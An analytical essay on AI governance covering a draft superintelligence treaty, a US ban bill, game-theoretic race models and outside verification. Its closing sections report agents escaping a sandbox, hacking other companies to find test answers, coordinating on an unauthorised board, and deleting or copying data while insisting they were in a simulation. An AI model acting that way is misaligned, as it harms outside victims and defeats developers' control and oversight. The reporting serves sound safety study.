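Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It defines superintelligence as AI with superhuman abilities that would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would rarely have to apply this definition, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

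**Compute caps.** The agreement bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its training code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. Companies could keep running existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the main cap by mid-2025, so people could keep using existing chatbots but would not get better ones.

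**Registration of chips.** Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The owners keep their chips, but inspectors monitor how they use them. Governments update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a secret project with that many chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, but two years to reach 10^24.

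Four kinds of research are restricted: training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for better AI chips. Restricted research is either "controlled", meaning it can continue if officials monitor it, or "prohibited", meaning nobody may fund, teach, publish or host it. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

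The draft leaves the boundary between controlled and prohibited research to the Research Controls division of a new technical body, in which every member country has a representative. The division can reclassify work at a researcher's request or when conditions change.

The technical body's director-general submits proposed changes to the compute caps or research boundaries to an executive council. The council at first consists of only the United States and China, and either can veto a change. In an emergency, the director-general can change these limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The veto protects both governments from rules they dislike, but either could also use it to block a necessary tightening of a cap or keep a cap that is no longer useful.

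**Enforcement.** Each country would set up an agency to punish illegal research. American and Chinese officials would be allowed to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a country broke the agreement or never joined it, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its projects. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, except that members would have agreed in advance on what justifies it and on how to settle disputes before resorting to it.

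### How the draft would treat a borderline project

Suppose a hospital research group wants software that spots a rare childhood cancer on scans, but has only 300 examples. Most training methods need far more, so the group invents one that learns from a tenth as much data.

The project starts out unrestricted because medical diagnosis is a specific application. It is also small, and a training run of 10^21 operations would not need approval. But the research rules apply at any size, and a method that needs a tenth of the data for scans might also need a tenth of the data for language. It could then make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, and research that does this is the first kind of restricted work.

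The division would probably classify the method as controlled while its wider use was uncertain. The group could continue, but officials would review its work. If the group wanted a run of 10^23 operations, the inspectors would have to refuse at first, because a new method isn't on the approved list. The group could ask for one of the draft's exceptions for medical technology. If someone showed that the method worked on language models, the division would probably prohibit it, and the group could no longer publish or teach it. The draft would have the group report the finding through a secure channel for accidental discoveries.

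The obvious way to find out whether the method works on language is to try it, but the agreement exists to prevent that experiment. The division could ask experts to judge from the description instead, though they would sometimes be wrong. Cautious experts would restrict a lot of harmless medical research.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a simpler American ban on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had safety rules in place. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, the same penalty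 as for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", in which they would be dissolved.

The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. These traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

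Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill's sponsors said when introducing it that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The penalties also cover reckless violations, so a manager who ignored an obvious risk could be guilty without meaning to break the law.

The sponsors could answer that today's models are already dangerous and that the bill is meant to stop them. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to alter a model instead of destroying it. But the ban on possession is hard to defend. Read literally, it could criminalize someone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model, and no department could remove the dangerous capabilities from every copy. MIRI's draft is stricter than the bill in most respects, but it lets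 people keep running existing models.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced, "We will only encourage superintelligence", although he appeared to use the word for AI in general.

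In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement and might win some Republican votes. It would need to define that term, which the existing bill uses once without defining. The definition would have to make clear whether the ban covered research like Anthropic's, which AI speeds up but people still direct.

### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition can establish when a model has become superintelligent. The changing definition in the US bill gives this some support. In the summary of 3 September, superintelligence included a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to a copy of the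 sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system as good as an average person at most things might have been illegal under the first version but legal under the second.

MIRI proposes banning measurable steps towards superintelligence, such as training runs above a compute cap. An inspector can count operations without having to judge whether a model is smarter than a person. However, a compute cap also stops large training runs that would have produced harmless models.

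Raus would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and amend them where necessary. That makes sense for harms that courts can punish and victims can survive, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who fear a harm so severe that no courts would be left to enforce the law.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then after *t* years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that needs

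10^24 × 3^*t*

operations today. After five years this is about 2.4 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold for a frontier model. To keep the rules equally strict, governments would have to reduce the limit on unregistered chips at the same rate. An allowance of sixteen H100s would shrink to less than one within three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong.

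This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute. A ban would slow the trend, since researchers make many of these discoveries by training large models. But a single good idea can greatly weaken a cap. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

Existing models are now a bigger problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues let companies keep running them partly because models in August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. By late 2026 models plainly could, so a company might obey the compute cap while using its models on registered chips to look for better algorithms. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check what people ask models to do, which is more intrusive than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues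 warned that delay would make verification harder, perhaps impossible, and their draft would probably already need to add these checks.

### Whether governments should police research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend doing so in this case by citing precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Since 1946, American law has treated information about how to make nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

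Neither precedent fits well. The biologists agreed to their limits, whereas many AI researchers would oppose a ban. The nuclear rule may violate the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. Another precedent in the paper is discouraging. Until 1996 the United States controlled encryption as a weapon, which held back a technology that now protects ordinary online payments.

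A government that interviews researchers and tracks their jobs could also use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would have accepted the surveillance for very little benefit.

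### Whether states would defect

Raus expects China to ignore any ban and says an American one would only restrict the United States. This is a stronger objection to the US bill than to MIRI's draft treaty. The bill would stop American companies at once and direct the government to seek agreements abroad, which it might not get. The treaty would bind China from the start, and it gives other countries a reason to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. A country outside the agreement would find it hard to make its own chips, since one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced ones.

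A member might still cheat. Catching it would depend on how well inspectors could verify compliance and how much time they had. If governments destroyed all AI chips, a defector might need ten years or more to rebuild the industry. In their draft, Scher and colleagues choose to let members keep their chips so that people can go on using AI, and accept that a defector could then move much faster. They also admit that leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence themselves.

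Neither government wanted such an agreement when MIRI published its proposal. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control has often started.

### What people would give up

A ban would delay whatever good superintelligence might do, including any lives it might save. Its supporters reply that people can have many of the benefits without the danger. Aguirre's proposed tools and MIRI's exceptions would both include new systems for medicine and science. Their reply is convincing for tasks like reading scans or predicting the shape of a protein, where specialised systems already do well, but less so for work that combines knowledge from many fields, for which people now use general models.

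One possible loss from a ban is the help more capable models could give with alignment research. Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers on an open safety problem, so more capable ones might do in months what would take people decades. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. Models weak enough to be safe might not solve alignment, and people would have to trust the work of stronger models before knowing how to make them trustworthy. But a ban could still let existing models do safety research.

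### What would end the ban

| Proposal | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft | Possible conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project | World leaders; the United States and China could each veto a higher cap |
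| Aguirre's proposal | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern such systems | "Humanity as a whole" |
| US bill, ban on superintelligence | Nothing, because it is permanent | A later Congress could repeal it |
| US bill, pause on advanced AI | A working regulator with safety rules and a review process | The new department |

The American pause has the easiest test to meet, because Congress could set up a department and the department could publish rules within a few years. But meeting the test would show only that the rules existed, and they might not be good.

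MIRI's conditions come closer to a real test of safety, but the ban would make it harder to gather the evidence needed to meet them. Researchers would mostly study models below the cap, while Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable ones. Amodei gave a similar reason for rejecting the 2023 pause. To address this, the draft allows exceptions above the cap for safety evaluations. The monitored project could also raise capability in small steps and check at each one whether the methods still worked, though researchers would have to guess whether they would work at the next.

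A theory that explained why an alignment method works would be better evidence. Engineers can approve a bridge before anyone drives over it because they understand how steel behaves under load, but nobody understands trained models that well. Some scientists would remain unconvinced even with such a theory, though a broad consensus doesn't require all of them. Aguirre's condition is harder to meet in one respect, because humanity has no institution for deciding as a whole.

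If lifting the ban requires proof that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it, probably nobody will ever provide that proof. Developers might meet a standard closer to the one for a new reactor design, with a well-understood theory and years of results from smaller systems, but that could easily take decades. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might be too short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

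## Does a lead make development safer, or does competition?

A worldwide ban would end the race to build superintelligence. Without one, the distance between competing developers matters. Many supporters of restricted access want a careful developer to be well ahead so that it can take its time, while many supporters of openness want several developers of similar strength so that none can dominate. Whether a lead makes development safer also matters for pacing, because a developer that slows down alone gives up some of its lead.

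### Why a close race can rule out safety work

The size of a lead affects whether a developer has time for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to add once the rest of the system works. A developer that is a year ahead can add it and still finish first. One that is two months ahead will lose its lead before the work is half done, so it may skip the mechanism. This is a race dynamic, in which each developer accepts more risk to avoid falling behind.

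Safety may also make the finished system less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A coalition with most of the world's compute might accept that handicap and stay ahead, but one of several evenly matched companies probably could not. The handicap might last only until researchers found a better method. If it were permanent, Bostrom suggests, the leader could use its lead to arrange global coordination that stops anyone from launching faster, less safe systems. A developer able to do this would have the kind of power that supporters of openness fear.

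Askell and colleagues point out that coming first may be less valuable than both arguments assume. Companies that enter a market late can build on the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clear. AI development may also have no end point, in which case a company that lost the lead for six months could win it back. These points are less reassuring for superintelligence than for chatbots. Askell and colleagues accept that if progress became extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably widen, and a leader might use its advantage to undermine the others.

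### A formal model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument into a mathematical model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in capability affect which team wins much more than differences in safety do.

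A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

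In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

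or complete safety if the result is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level rises with its lead, which is Bostrom's argument for a lead. A leader that is *Δ* ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead takes every precaution.

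With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity generally increase the risk, and the risk is generally lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many others. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge or agree on common aims would usually help.

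These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is a single winner and a single moment of danger, and that every precaution slows development. It leaves out the possibility that people learn from an earlier accident or that a government steps in.

### Whether rivals should know where they stand

The advice to keep teams ignorant of one another conflicts with the view that developers should publish their capabilities. Later models suggest that the advice holds only in some races.

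Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that in their model of two competing states the stronger one usually wins but may not. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and slash safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In other races, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. However, not knowing even one's own capability is never more dangerous than knowing it.

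Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and quickly built long-range missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly revealed a small Soviet lead and started the space race. These examples show that both effects are plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show which effect is more common.

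It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers grow surer of what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more on speed than on safety. AI progress may be becoming more predictable too. OpenAI can track its progress on one scale from GPT-3.5 onwards, although it can't predict which abilities will appear next.

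In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh give companies time to respond to one another. Two companies choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible capability progress, *α* the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks as its rival's capability grows. The companies' behaviour then depends on the danger of racing, *λ*:

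- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they cannot sustain a slower pace, because racing pays better.
- If *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at all times is no longer a stable outcome, but keeping pace with safety is.

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example with *λ* = 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. Even this small loss gives it a reason to race, so both companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

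A tie is dangerous in the 2013 model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it can end the danger. When the companies in their model cooperate, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety allows. Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company that can hide its best AI model for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, a long enough delay makes cooperation impossible.

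This model fits AI companies better than the 2013 model does, because they release something every few weeks and watch each other's releases. If a company could complete the final stage of development before anyone reacted, the 2013 model's finding that information can increase risk would matter again. Disclosing capabilities therefore looks useful now but may become riskier close to superintelligence.

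### How the number of developers changes the risk

Bostrom argues that a large enough pool of capable developers will probably contain at least one that is willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A short calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of going ahead, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is

1 − 0.95^*n*

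which is about 14% for 3 developers and 64% for 20. The 5% covers the whole dangerous period. If it were the chance each year, even three developers would reach 54% within five years.

Real developers don't decide independently. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and face the same investors, so they tend to be careful or careless together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a panic, perhaps over a report that China is about to win, and each developer has a 32% chance of going ahead in a panic and a 2% chance otherwise. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 12% with 3 developers and 40% with 20. If all of them always made the same choice, that chance would be 5% for any number of developers.

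But correlation means that when one developer goes ahead, the others probably will too, leaving the world with several unsafe systems instead of one. More competition may also raise each developer's 5% chance of taking the risk. If competition among twenty developers doubled that chance to 10%, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one took the risk would be 88%.

Unequal ability matters at least as much. If only 3 of the 20 developers can build superintelligence at first, the risk starts at 14% and rises as the others catch up. The leaders' advantage gives everyone time to find better safeguards or agree on rules. That time shrinks if developers publish their weights or code, or if someone steals them.

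Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the danger comes from competition. In the model, three companies go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they share a common limit on the fraction of compute they spend on capability research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so they are not evidence that racing is this dangerous. The more useful result is that most of the difference between the two cases disappears when the companies no longer compete for a prize.

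In Gan's model, adding companies gives each one a stronger incentive to race. If a single company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so slowing alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company. This counts against the idea that a careful leader can set the pace by itself.

Gan also finds a case where complete openness would slow the race. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Bostrom expects openness to have the opposite effect because it brings rivals closer together. The two conclusions differ because Gan assumes companies share everything immediately, whereas real ones publish late and keep some research private. A company that could add one secret idea to everyone else's published work would still have a reason to race.

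### The case for competition

A lead gives a developer time for safety work, but the developer still has to choose to do it. It could instead use the time to build a more capable system and extend its lead. In the 2013 model it has no reason to extend its lead, since the race ends when the first AI works. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sometimes does extend it, when safety is too far behind for waiting to seem worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project's leaders kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Those leaders had got into the habit of hurrying, or had found other reasons to.

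When one developer leads, others are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Participants in an experiment are a poor proxy for a company's board, but the result suggests that one developer's secure lead may make its rivals more reckless.

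Whether a lead makes development safer may depend, between states, on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in earlier models, a wider gap was safer when hostility was low but more dangerous when it was high. A larger American lead might therefore make American companies more careful and China less so.

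Competitors can also find one another's mistakes, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5's safeguards. A company with no rivals would have fewer skilled outsiders looking for its failures. Askell and colleagues add that customers reward safer products if they can tell which ones are safer. Customers usually can't judge a complex AI model themselves, so a competitor's criticism may be especially useful to them.

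Competition works best against faults that hurt customers. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that falls on other people or is hard to trace. Rivals also can't test a model that hasn't been released, and the most dangerous model may be an unreleased one.

Amodei thinks competition can improve safety through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, publishes its methods and attracts people who value the practice, so other companies copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

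He acknowledges a tension in this strategy. A company has more influence if it leads, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He also says the Race to the Top works to some extent for companies that aren't leading. This weakens the case for trying to lead, because a company in second place could do much of the same good if it can still get others to copy its precautions.

Companies do copy some of each other's practices, but the copied version can be weaker. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, but on narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues found that several leading developers had adopted common safety measures, but that there was limited evidence these work in the long term.

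### How close the leaders are, and what they have given up

The leading companies are close together by public measures. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its capability index for about a year after being released in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay in first place, at a little over three months. These figures may understate how long a company leads, because a model also loses first place when its own developer releases a better one.

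OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were almost level on Artificial Analysis's benchmark in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out 47 days later, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. By 26 November the two companies' best public models were tied at about 174, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. Google was close too, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month.

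Bostrom's six-month pause would therefore last longer than any model since GPT-4 has held the lead. A leader might be further ahead in private, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models they haven't released. But the leader couldn't be sure of this without knowing what unreleased models its rivals had.

The clearest signs that companies will trade speed for safety are OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's decision to delay its next big training run until January. Two months after its pause, OpenAI was still competitive, tied for the best public model, though nobody knows how far ahead it would have been without the pause. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check what it would have earned otherwise.

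There is also weak evidence that guardrails hurt performance. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some users balked at the guardrails on Claude Fable 5, and that OpenAI was catching up by some measures. The article also describes companies turning to cheaper models because of rising costs, so the guardrails may have had little to do with OpenAI's gains.

Other behaviour looks more like an ordinary race. In the first week of October, soon after their chief executives called for slower progress, Anthropic released a new model, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT and Google announced a new agent for office work. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* treats these releases as a sign that nobody had paused. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its model was small and cheap and probably did little to advance the frontier.

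The 2013 model's formula for the leader's safety implies that two companies this close would take almost no precautions. Both took some costly ones, so the model's prediction has been too pessimistic so far. One likely reason is that losing first place for a few weeks isn't yet a disaster for anyone. Both companies also acted after AI models had broken into outside systems, while governments and the public were paying attention. These conditions might not hold near superintelligence, when a company might think a few weeks would decide everything.

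Bostrom is probably right that a developer needs some slack to finish slow or expensive safety work, but a lead doesn't give it a reason to use that slack well. Competition seems good at spreading precautions that take little effort, such as publishing a test result, and much worse at getting developers to accept long delays. A rule that slowed every leading developer would provide the slack without requiring anyone to trust the leading company. Unlike a single company's lead, it would also leave rivals in place to criticise one another.

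### What would settle the matter

Nobody can repeat the race to superintelligence with different leads and compare the results, so the best evidence would come from how developers behave as the gaps between them change. For example, evaluators could record how long each company tests a new model before using or releasing it, and how far ahead the company believed it was. If companies tested for longer when their leads grew, that would support Bostrom. If they used the extra time to start training the next model sooner, that would support his critics.

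The companies that are behind matter just as much. If they cut their testing after a rival's breakthrough, a lead makes some developers safer and others more dangerous, and the overall effect depends on whether those behind can still catch up. The best test of the Race to the Top would be a practice that puts the company adopting it at a disadvantage. If Anthropic kept a new model out of capability research for 90 days and lost first place as a result, and OpenAI and Google then adopted the same wait without a law requiring it, Amodei's theory would look much stronger than it does now.

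The most useful figure would be the share of compute each company devotes to safety, both when it is ahead and when it is behind. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was to include a check of how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.

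## Can outsiders verify that development is under control?

Outside oversight, pacing and a ban all depend on someone being able to check what developers are doing. People may doubt whether a model behaves as its developer intends, whether a company does what it says, or whether another country is keeping an agreement. Each doubt needs different evidence, and resolving one does little to resolve the others. For example, a country could obey a treaty while one of its companies misled the public, and an honest company could fail to notice what its own models were doing.

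### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a routine internal test of how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) says the models were trying to find the answers to the test.

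OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on a task by themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Cheating on the test doesn't explain everything they did. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

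Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, so for five days the public knew that an AI had attacked a company but not whose AI it was. Hugging Face is an AI company with the skill to notice and analyse such an attack, whereas a hospital might have taken much longer to do so.

OpenAI then let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. Redwood Research called this an excellent precedent, but the investigation was narrow. METR's report (2026) concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. The outsiders could therefore establish much of what the agents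 did that week, but not whether the same thing would happen again.

That requires finding out why training produced models that behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of root causes, ideally with experiments in which developers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These experiments would be expensive because each one requires training a model again, though a smaller model might be enough to test some explanations.

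### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth on 9 September. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

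| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the internet was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
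| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Decided it was using a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts it should have covered. The fourth incident happened in January, but staff did not come across it until August, while collecting material for METR.

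The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. At a minute per transcript, one person working full time would need more than 75 years to read the 9.2 million, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI. Its assurance about Claude's behaviour therefore rests partly on Claude's judgement. An outside evaluator with the same transcripts would have the same problem but could reduce it by using another company's model and reading a random sample by hand.

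Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. In its September analysis, Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. It also regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

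A regulator who had only the July explanation might have asked only for better network settings. Under the September explanation, training needs to change as well. The developer took six weeks to correct its account even though it had all the records. Anthropic has since given METR at least eight weeks to investigate for itself, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees free to share confidential information.

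### What the incidents show about developers' control

Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with one another, hidden what they did or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the public safeguards are on. That is reasonable, but one would also expect a developer to watch most closely when testing a dangerous ability. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic could presumably have stopped any of them immediately if someone had known there was a reason to.

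Testing before release had given the company no warning either. In a later exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took comparable actions about 30% of the time. Both newer models first wrote that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so it's hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

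Anthropic has since built monitors that block actions as they happen, and reports that these reliably catch the behaviour. It also says that monitoring gets harder as models advance. So monitors need to be tested again on every new model, preferably by someone who didn't build them.

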